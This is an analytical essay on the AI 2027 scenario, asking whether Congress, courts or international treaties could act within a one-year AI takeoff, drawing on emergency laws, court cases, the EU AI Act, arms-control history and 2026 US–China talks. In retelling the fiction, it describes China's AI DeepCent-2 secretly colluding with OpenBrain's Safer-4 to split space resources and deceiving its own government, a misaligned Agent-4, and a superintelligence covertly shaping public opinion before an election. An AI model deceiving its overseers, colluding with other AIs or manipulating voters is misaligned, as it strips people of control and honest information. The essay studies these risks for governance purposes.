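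The President himself decides how to deal with China. In February 2028, after earlier diplomacy fails, Safer-3 describes three strategies. America could hold its AIs back and risk falling behind, race ahead until it can crush China, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race. The United States then announces special economic zones where AIs can build a robot economy without the usual red tape, and China does the same.

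The committee next has to decide what help Safer-3 may give candidates in the 2028 election, since it could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members support different candidates, and because their records are shared, none of them can get advice in secret. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, because this would benefit the public as well as the government. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. The committee decides to give both major parties the same access. Some members act out of idealism, but there is also an implicit threat that someone would expose an unfair decision. The members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee chooses the winner.

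Outsiders can therefore still influence the committee, as long as its members fear exposure. But when a smaller version of OpenBrain's new superintelligence, Safer-4, becomes available in May 2028, the public doesn't know it has instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. That may well help the Vice President, who is running on the administration's record of keeping OpenBrain under control.

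### "Much too slow"

By September 2028 the Vice President has a five-point lead, helped by a peace treaty with China that the two countries' AIs negotiated in July. When people at town halls ask him who controls the AIs, he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4, but gives no details. He doesn't mention that this committee includes the President, several of the President's allies and up to ten technology executives.

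The Vice President's opponent demands more information and says that Congress should control the AI, not an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be "much too slow" while the situation is still changing so fast. This mostly satisfies the public, and the Vice President wins the election in November.

The Vice President's answer is the story's plainest statement of the argument from speed, but he gives it five months after the takeoff ended with ASI in April, when the treaty has already reduced the danger of war. The argument still has some basis because the economy is changing very fast, but he is using it to defend an existing arrangement that favors his own side, since few committee members support his opponent. The general election also comes late, seven months after ASI.

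Kokotajlo and colleagues don't share the Vice President's view. In an appendix, they write that extending control from the committee to Congress would be progress, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. They describe the slowdown ending as their best guess at how humanity might muddle through with luck, hard work on alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles", but they don't recommend it.

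In July 2026, they recommended something very different. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they called for a deal between all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen told Axios that superintelligence would then take many years to develop, perhaps a decade, "as opposed to just a single year".

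## Could Congress or the courts act within a year?

Congress has passed major laws in under two weeks, and the Supreme Court has settled disputes with the government in less than two months. In the slowdown ending, the Vice President claims that Congress would be "much too slow". The claim is wrong about passing a law or stopping an official, but closer to the truth about regulating a complicated technology.

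### Why speed is supposed to favor the executive

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that one person should hold executive power, because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" decline as the number of people grows. He wanted legislatures to decide more slowly. There, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", since quarrels between parties encourage deliberation and check excesses.

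But Hamilton's argument counts against the scenario's Oversight Committee. He rejected an executive council of six to twelve people because he thought an artful leader could easily unite so small a group behind a common scheme, and its members could blame one another for mistakes. The committee has ten members at first and ten to twenty later. Hamilton also thought an energetic executive was safe only if it depended on the people and answered for its decisions, but in the scenario the Vice President gives voters no details about who sits on the committee.

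The political theorist William Scheuerman extended the argument to modern life in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). His earlier essay, *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), argues that technology and the economy have been speeding up for more than 150 years, so governments have to respond to change more and more quickly. If the executive is the branch best equipped to act quickly, it gains power at the expense of legislatures and courts, even if nobody intends this. A takeoff that fits years of research into weeks would be an extreme case of this acceleration.

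Scheuerman doesn't welcome this result. An executive that gains power in emergencies has a reason to exaggerate or even invent them. A legislature that hurries to keep up gives up the deliberation that justifies its authority, and its laws go out of date sooner. He also doubts that executives are so fast. A modern executive is a collection of competing agencies, not Hamilton's "one man", and even dictatorships can be slow to do simple things. Large groups, meanwhile, can now exchange views far more quickly than in Hamilton's day. Scheuerman adds that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has made executives more powerful.

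The White House's behavior in AI 2027 fits these doubts rather well. The President sees an early version of Agent-3 in May 2027, but his administration doesn't begin to treat AI research as an emergency until August. Congress passed each of the emergency laws described below in less time than that.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a different case for executive power. Their *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks with the financial crisis of 2008. They think it "practically inevitable" that legislators, judges and the public will hand sweeping powers to the executive in a serious crisis. This is partly because the executive can act faster, but also because the public demands action, nobody is sure what is happening, and legislators and judges know that they understand less than the executive does.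 In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that public opinion and elections restrain Presidents much more than the law does, even in normal times.

*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Aziz Huq's 2012 review of that book, points to a White House meeting on 25 September 2008. The crisis was acute and highly technical, so by Posner and Vermeule's account Congress should have deferred to the Treasury. But the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority and needed a new law. As the meeting broke up, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee and begged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for help. Huq concludes that law and politics restrain Presidents together, because legal powers such as control of spending give political opponents something to bargain with.

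Posner has since called the popular reading of the book a caricature. In a blog post, *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed.*, he writes that he and Vermeule never thought Presidents were entirely unconstrained. He adds that most of Presidents' power came from Congress, which can formally take it back. This brings the two sides fairly close together, but Congress may still have little leverage over a President during a takeoff. Paulson knelt because he needed something that only Congress could give. In the scenario, the President hardly needs Congress, because he already has a contract with OpenBrain and the Defense Production Act, and private investors and customers pay for most of the research.

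### Emergency laws in 2001, 2008 and 2020

| Law | Starting point | Signed | Days | Main power given to the executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 18 September 2001 | 7 | Force against whoever the President determines was behind the attacks |
| Patriot Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Wider surveillance and investigation |
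| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Treasury draft of 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 | Up to $700 billion to buy almost any financial asset |
| CARES Act | First Senate bill, 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 | Up to $500 billion for loans and to support Federal Reserve lending |

The 2001 authorization has no end date and names no country or organization. Presidents of both parties have relied on it for military operations in many countries. Posner and Vermeule note that Congress pushed back in 2001 and didn't give the Bush administration everything it asked for in either law. The administration still ended up with far more power than it had before the attacks.

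In 2008 Congress approved a financial rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's first draft, but the Treasury decided what to spend the money on. The draft would have barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. Four days later Congress passed a revised bill that allowed limited court review and created several oversight bodies with no power to compel anything. The bill also let the Treasury buy more kinds of assets than the draft had. The Treasury soon dropped its plan to buy bad mortgage assets and bought shares in banks instead. When Congress failed to pass a separate rescue for carmakers, the Treasury used money from the October law to rescue them anyway.

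This did not lead to lasting one-man rule. According to The New Rambler's *Review of To the Edge*, the political scientist Philip Wallach agrees in his book on the crisis that officials improvised their legal authority and often thought about legitimacy only afterwards. But he sees no sign that a leader claiming to speak for the whole people came to power as a result. That is some comfort, although the officials of 2008 were handling money and had nothing like a superintelligence.

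The CARES Act, the relief law passed at the start of the COVID pandemic, shows that a law passed quickly can still be specific. Congress set the payment to most adults at $1,200 and the supplement to unemployment benefits at $600 a week, and left officials little choice about either. The IRS began making payments in about two weeks, because it already had most people's details. Officials had much more discretion over the loan fund, so Congress created a special inspector general to oversee it. On the day he signed the law, President Trump objected to a clause under which the inspector general would report obstruction directly to Congress, and said his administration would not interpret it as allowing such reports without presidential supervision.

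Congress could therefore pass a law in the middle of a takeoff. If it had begun work when the Agent-4 memo leaked in October 2027 and taken 13 days, as it did in 2008, the law would have been in force by mid-November at the latest, before ASI arrives in either ending. AI would have advanced about as much in those 13 days as it normally does in 11 months, so the law would have needed to avoid technical details likely to change.

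The precedents are less encouraging about the content of such a law. All four laws followed a shock that everybody could see, but in the scenario the public is always behind on what the AIs can do. AI 2027 explains in a note that the AIs are best at AI research, which OpenBrain keeps to itself, and that the company even treats the danger of this ability as a reason to keep it secret. The leak is the first comparable shock, and it comes seven months into the takeoff.

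The President also wanted all four laws. He could veto a law that slowed OpenBrain down, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. Congress can override a veto quickly when it has the votes, as it did in five days in September 2016, but that was the only time it overrode President Obama in eight years. In the scenario, the legislators who most want to stop AI come mainly from the opposition party, so a two-thirds majority is unlikely. A law that the President asks for could pass quickly, but it would probably give more power to the people already in charge.

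### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of how slowly legislatures regulate AI.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | – |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months |
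| December 2027 | First duties for high-risk systems, after postponement | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Remaining duties for high-risk systems, after postponement | 7 years 3 months |

The time between the proposal and the first high-risk duties is at least six times as long as a thirteen-month takeoff. AI also changed while the legislators were working. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so Parliament and the member states had to add such rules during the negotiations.

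The high-risk duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards for compliance weren't ready, and many countries were late in naming enforcement authorities. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties, as the National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

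The amendment took only eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. It also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, and the European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban took effect that month. So the same institutions that needed more than six years for the high-risk rules added a ban and brought it into force in little over a year. A ban is quicker because it needs no detailed standards for doing the banned activity safely.

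The EU never treated AI as an emergency, so its timetable is a fair guide to how long detailed regulation ordinarily takes, but it doesn't establish the shortest time it could take.

### What a court needs before it can act

American federal courts can act only when someone brings them a concrete dispute. They cannot open an investigation themselves just because something looks dangerous. The person suing needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury, caused by the defendant, that a ruling could remedy. That person then has to prove the case with evidence.

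Secrecy can defeat a case at the first of these steps. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages or certainly would. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed a related program by leaking a secret order that the phone company Verizon had received. As a Verizon customer, the American Civil Liberties Union could now show that the government was collecting its records, which gave it standing. It sued within a week, but an appeals court didn't find the program unlawful until May 2015, almost two years later.

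Courts can be much faster. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' lawyers were in court the next day. A judge ruled against the seizure on 29 April, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after the order. Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for seven weeks.

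The Pentagon Papers case was faster still. The *New York Times* began publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War on 13 June 1971. Two days later the government went to court and obtained a temporary order to stop the articles. The Supreme Court heard the case on 26 June and allowed publication on 30 June, 17 days after the first article. The government presented some of its evidence in closed hearings, so secret material doesn't in itself prevent a quick decision. But Justice Harlan objected to the speed in his dissent, calling the Court "almost irresponsibly feverish" in handling the case.

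Both decisions would fit easily into a one-year takeoff. But each concerned a public act, and the steel companies and the newspapers had good lawyers and strong reasons to fight in court. The main question in each case was also what the law allowed, and judges are used to answering such questions quickly. A case about whether Agent-4 was misaligned would instead depend on technical evidence that OpenBrain's own researchers disagree about.

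In the scenario, the closest parallel to the steel seizure is the President's use of the Defense Production Act to pool the AI companies' computing power. A company that refused would have had a serious case. Truman lost partly because no law authorized the seizure, whereas the scenario's President at least has a statute to cite. But Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and a court would have to decide whether the remaining powers allow the pooling. The question never comes up because the companies, the plaintiffs with the most obvious injury, agree not to sue.

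Other possible plaintiffs have weaker cases. Employees who lose their jobs for lack of a security clearance could sue, but courts rarely question the merits of a clearance decision. Wiretapped employees would first have to find out about the wiretaps. Ordinary citizens might fear a catastrophe, but federal courts usually reject claims based on a fear that everyone shares.

Even with a good plaintiff, judges may hesitate. Posner and Vermeule argue that courts hold back at the start of an emergency and reassert themselves once the fear fades. The Supreme Court first ruled on the merits of presidential power over counterterrorism in 2004, almost three years after the September 11 attacks. It ruled against the Bush administration's military commissions in 2006, and ruled in 2008 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention. It did not order anyone's release in either case.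 If courts responded as slowly to a one-year takeoff, it would be over before they ruled.

### Two AI disputes from 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is one recent indication of how quickly the courts act. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline at a meeting on 24 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The White House in AI 2027 holds the same law in reserve.

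Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with the company, then formally designated it a risk under two statutes. This led to parallel suits in two courts, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the President's order |
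|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. | 10 |
| 26 March | California court suspends the measures before it | 27 |
| 8 April | Washington court refuses to suspend the second designation | 40 |
| 27 August | California court rules for Anthropic | 181 |
| 25 September | Washington court upholds the second designation | 210 |

The first ruling came in less than four weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). It was a preliminary injunction, which preserves the existing situation while a case continues. A judge can grant one without settling every disputed fact if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. This tool would matter most in a takeoff. If the same dispute had begun when OpenBrain finished Agent-3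 in March 2027, an injunction could have come in April, but the final rulings would have come in September and October, when the company was already using Agent-4.

The two courts reached opposite results. In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three decisions it was supposed to explain. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. In September the Washington court upheld the other designation, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was two to one, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's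 view that the department "had ample support" for seeing a security risk. The rulings are not wholly inconsistent, since the California court also accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. But they show that a court may hear a case quickly and still do little to resist a claim of national security.

Unlike the scenario's disputes, the case also had a written record. The President gave his order on social media, the department sent the company formal letters, and Anthropic had months of emails with officials to show the court. Most importantly, Anthropic was willing to fight its largest potential customer, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the President and its rivals accept a deal.

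The second dispute bears more directly on who may stop a takeoff. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

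The choice of law helps the plaintiffs because they don't have to prove a future catastrophe to bring the case. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. That is much easier to show. The law also allows a court to order a company to stop. The hard part will be persuading a judge that building a more capable model is an unfair business practice, and that a court rather than a legislature should halt an entire industry. I don't expect a court to issue such an order quickly, and even a partial success would lead to appeals.

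### What each branch can do in a year

Congress can block a President's policy within months if the policy needs its funding. In June 1973 it attached a ban on bombing Cambodia to a spending bill. President Nixon vetoed the bill, but the government's funding was about to run out, and within days he signed a compromise that ended the bombing on 15 August. More recently, Huq notes, Congress prevented President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by refusing to pay for the transfers. Refusing funding would be less effective against OpenBrain. Congress could cut off the defense contract, and with it the legal basis of the Oversight Committee, but it would have to prohibit the research to stop it, because the company could otherwise continue with private money and less supervision.

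Congress can also investigate without waiting for a leak. At *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, members discussed AIs that escape human control, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network urged them to set up a classified program to test for this danger. Hearings with willing witnesses take only days or weeks to arrange, but an unwilling witness can delay testifying for longer than the takeoff lasts. The House subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. Prosecutors have been faster. In 1974, 97 days after the subpoena for President Nixon's tapes, the Watergate special prosecutor obtained a Supreme Court ruling that Nixon must hand them over, but he was preparing for a criminal trial and knew that the tapes existed.

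Courts can stop a specific act, or order someone to hand over specific evidence, within a few weeks to a few months. They can't act until someone with an injury brings a case, and they can't supervise a research program whose details change every week.

A new regulator is the hardest thing to produce in a year, though the Transportation Security Administration was built that quickly. Congress created it in November 2001 and gave it a year to put federal screeners into more than 400 airports. The agency hired tens of thousands of people and met the deadline. But private companies were already screening passengers, so the work was familiar and the agency could train people quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which needed specialists, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, almost two years after the 2008 financial crisis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer,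 December 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would take 18 months to start.

An AI regulator would also have trouble finding staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting at the Capitol in September 2025, where experts warned that the government lacked the capacity to respond to much more general and autonomous AIs. In the scenario, few people know what the best models can do, and most of them work for OpenBrain. Congress could create a regulator in the autumn of 2027, but the agency would have to recruit most of its experts from the company it regulated.

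## Could governments reach an international agreement within a year?

Governments have sometimes agreed on arms control within weeks, but usually after years of preparation, and only where each side could already monitor the other. In AI 2027, China first sounds out the United States in August 2027, and the two countries have a treaty by July 2028. Those eleven months would fit into a one-year takeoff, but in the scenario ASI arrives three months before the treaty, and AIs negotiate it.

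### Failed talks, then a treaty between AIs

America's allies can't press for an agreement early on because they don't know what OpenBrain has built. Britain's testing agreement covers only models that OpenBrain plans to release, so Britain doesn't learn about Agent-3 until August 2027, when the White House gives it and other close allies limited access. The EU is also behind, since OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. Foreign leaders demand a pause in October 2027, seven months into the takeoff. Most of them also have little to bargain with. Kokotajlo and colleagues give American companies 70% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, leaving 20% for everyone else.

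China has more leverage, and it has a strong motive to seek an agreement because it is two months behind and expects the gap to grow. In August, American diplomats consider whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. But their government prefers to extend its lead, and China's overtures fail.

A better opportunity comes in December, in the slowdown ending. The American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. China wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging all research into one international project, or creating an international regulator. Both governments have already been working on ways to enforce an agreement, but they end up doing nothing, and the United States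 tightens its export controls.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the main problem in December is "not technical but political". Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. But they also say neither trusts the technical mechanisms to catch the other cheating, whatever its engineers think. Doubts about verification are therefore part of the political problem, and better technology might reduce them.

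At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats say that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers OpenBrain's Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs divide the resources of space between them and write a peace treaty for the public as cover. To enforce it, both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI that will follow the treaty over any later order. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public treaty. This is hardly an agreement between governments, since superintelligences negotiate it and one government is deceived about what it has signed.

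### How to check that the other side has stopped

An appendix to AI 2027 describes four ways to verify an agreement. Intelligence agencies could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs, but a government might hide a run at a well-guarded site. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off. This is simple and reliable, but both countries would lose the use of a huge number of chips. Tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip is computing, so the countries could keep using AI without making it more capable, but each side would have to let the other help design the devices and supervise their installation. Better lie detectors could test officials, though politicians might not want such machines to exist.

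Each side would assume that the other had some hidden chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a hidden site with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast as before. If AI had been speeding up research 50 times, as in September 2027 of the scenario, the hidden site would still work at two and a half times the human pace.

The takeoff supplement suggests that cheaters could progress faster than this. It assumes that research with a tenth of the compute runs at 40% of its former speed, which implies about 30% of that speed with a twentieth of the compute. The 30% figure applies only if the amount of research labor stays the same. A hidden site would also have fewer chips to run its AI researchers, so its speed would probably be between 5% and 30% of the former speed. A few months of such cheating might be tolerable, but a halt lasting years would need much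 better inspection.

Some methods also take longer to set up than others. Inspectors could start checking known data centers soon after an agreement. In AI 2027, installing the treaty's new chips takes several months, even though superintelligences design them. Without that help, people would probably need longer, unless they had prepared the technology beforehand.

### Agreements from 1953 to 1989

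The table counts from the first formal proposal or the opening of negotiations, so the starting dates are partly a matter of judgment.

| Agreement | Start | Signature | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | December 1962 | June 1963 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, final talks only | July 1963 | August 1963 | 3 weeks | 3 months |
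| Partial Test Ban Treaty, all talks | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9 months | 2 years 1 month |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | October 1956 | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 6 months |

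The hotline between Washington and Moscow was easy to agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive, and both governments had seen how dangerous that was. The agreement set up a teleprinter link and restricted neither side's weapons, so there was nothing to verify, and it didn't need a Senate vote. The link was working ten weeks after the two governments signed.

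American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963, but their governments had been discussing a nuclear test ban for almost five years. They had been stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The final treaty left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from a distance. Negotiators didn't complete a treaty covering underground tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

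President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss it unless countries renounced the use of nuclear weapons, so the United States began with friendly governments, and the Soviet Union joined later. The agency approved its first system of safeguards in 1961, more than seven years after Eisenhower's proposal. That delay matters for an "IAEA for AI", one of the options in the scenario, because an agency is little use in a takeoff until it can inspect something.

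The Americans and Soviets took almost three years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They argued first about sharing nuclear weapons within NATO and then about who would inspect Western Europe's nuclear facilities. France and China joined only in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. More than twenty countries signed it nine months after negotiations on it opened. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits. Governments began with a modest commitment, to halve their use of the main chemicals by about 1999, and could tighten it later. They also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. But they had been negotiating about the ozone layer since 1982 and already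 had a framework convention. After the signing, the protocol took another 15 months to come into force.

In each of these cases, the talks dragged on while governments disagreed about what they wanted or how to verify compliance, and moved quickly once they had settled or set aside those disagreements. Lack of time wasn't the main obstacle, but a takeoff would leave little time for such disagreements to fade. The chance of an agreement would therefore depend heavily on how much progress governments had made on them before it started.

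### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China had made a small start before 2026. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries took a year to go from agreeing to talk to affirming a single shared principle, which required neither to give up much.

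Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, according to the Chinese account described in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China was still working out which officials to send and wanted technical rather than political talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favored a modest exchange of technical practices over anything like arms control. The Center for American Progress didn't expect a treaty either, but it urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, which is the most important subject for a takeoff.

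On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that they would also hold a dialogue on AI. The presidents had agreed to talk four months before the channel was announced, so a one-year takeoff would leave time to set up a similar channel.

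A channel between governments is useful only if someone answers. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a call that the Chinese military did not connect, and warns that the same could happen after a politically sensitive AI incident. It also cites a 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets through hacking. That agreement depended on judging a government's intent, and neither side trusted the other to do so.

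The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders may have reached a real understanding, but officials on the two sides could later disagree about what it was.

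The two governments also want different things. As in AI 2027, the country with more compute, the United States, is less interested in limits. In September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

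### The United Nations and the Paris Call

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the formal call from Barbados only asks countries to begin discussions, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

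The UN's record suggests that a year is very little time to reach an agreement. Its members promised in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in July 2026, 22 months after the promise. The process is slow partly because the UN tries to include every country. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Including them makes the process fairer, but the agreement most relevant to a takeoff would need only the few countries with large numbers of advanced chips.

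Smaller groups of countries and companies can act sooner. On 9 November, six countries, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The signers also support outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA says the text is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

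Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. According to allAfrica, he also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. This requirement resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol and could put pressure on companies that stay out. It would have less effect on a company like OpenBrain, which keeps its best models for its own research and has little need to sell them.

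### What could be ready in time

Governments could easily agree on a hotline or a joint statement within a year, and they have already made both kinds of agreement for AI. Neither would slow a takeoff, although a hotline could keep an accident from turning into a war.

A temporary mutual halt is also possible in a year, and it would do much more. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests once talks on a ban began at the end of October. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. The pause took about ten weeks to arrange, needed no treaty, and lasted almost three years. But each side could detect most of the other's tests from a distance, and both had just finished a large series of them, so they lost little by stopping at first. In a takeoff, the leading country would give up more by stopping, and research inside a data center is harder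 to detect than a nuclear explosion. Inspectors at the largest sites could partly solve the detection problem, if both governments let them in.

No agreement in the table created a working inspectorate within a year or put binding limits into force without years of earlier talks. A joint research project would probably also be slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory that Kokotajlo and colleagues mention as a model, took more than four years to get from a UNESCO resolution in June 1950 to a convention in force, even though its founders weren't racing one another.

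A halt could give negotiators time to reach these slower agreements, but only if they use it well. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, after nearly three years of talks, the two sides still hadn't agreed on inspections.

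## Is it the short time, or secrecy and rivalry, that leaves the choice to so few?

The short takeoff in AI 2027 can't be the only reason so few people make the decisions. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* does attribute the small group to speed. If AI moves this fast, he writes, there won't be time for a grassroots safety campaign or for legislation, and safety will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how much its other employees protest. But he also suggests having companies publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people could examine the plans instead of tens. That would widen the group without lengthening the takeoff.

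The scenario combines four causes. The takeoff is short. Only OpenBrain and part of the executive branch know what the AIs can do. Both fear losing to China. OpenBrain runs the computers, and the government's say over them comes mainly from its contract with the company.

The choice falls to so few people first because companies control the computers. A company normally needs nobody's permission to run its own model on chips it owns or rents, whether the takeoff lasts one year or ten. The other three causes help explain why nobody outside the company changes this. The table gives the likely result of changing one cause at a time. The entries are judgments, since no model covers these questions.

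| Change to the scenario | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|
| Everything is public from March 2027 | The President and OpenBrain from day to day, within any simple limits Congress sets |
| The takeoff lasts five years but stays secret | The President and OpenBrain, until a leak or a competitor ends the secrecy |
| China is years behind | The same people, but with time to consult others |
| Three American companies are level | Three sets of executives, unless the President merges the companies |

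### A public year and a secret five years

Suppose OpenBrain had to announce Agent-3 in March 2027 and report every later model as soon as it worked. The President and the company would still make the first decisions, because they have the chips and the contract. But in the median forecast, Congress would have thirteen months to respond. In the story, it has two months between the leak and ASI in the race ending, and six in the slowdown ending. Past emergency laws took between one and seven weeks. OpenBrain's competitors could also start lobbying in March instead of July, and foreign governments could ask for talks before the gap became so large.

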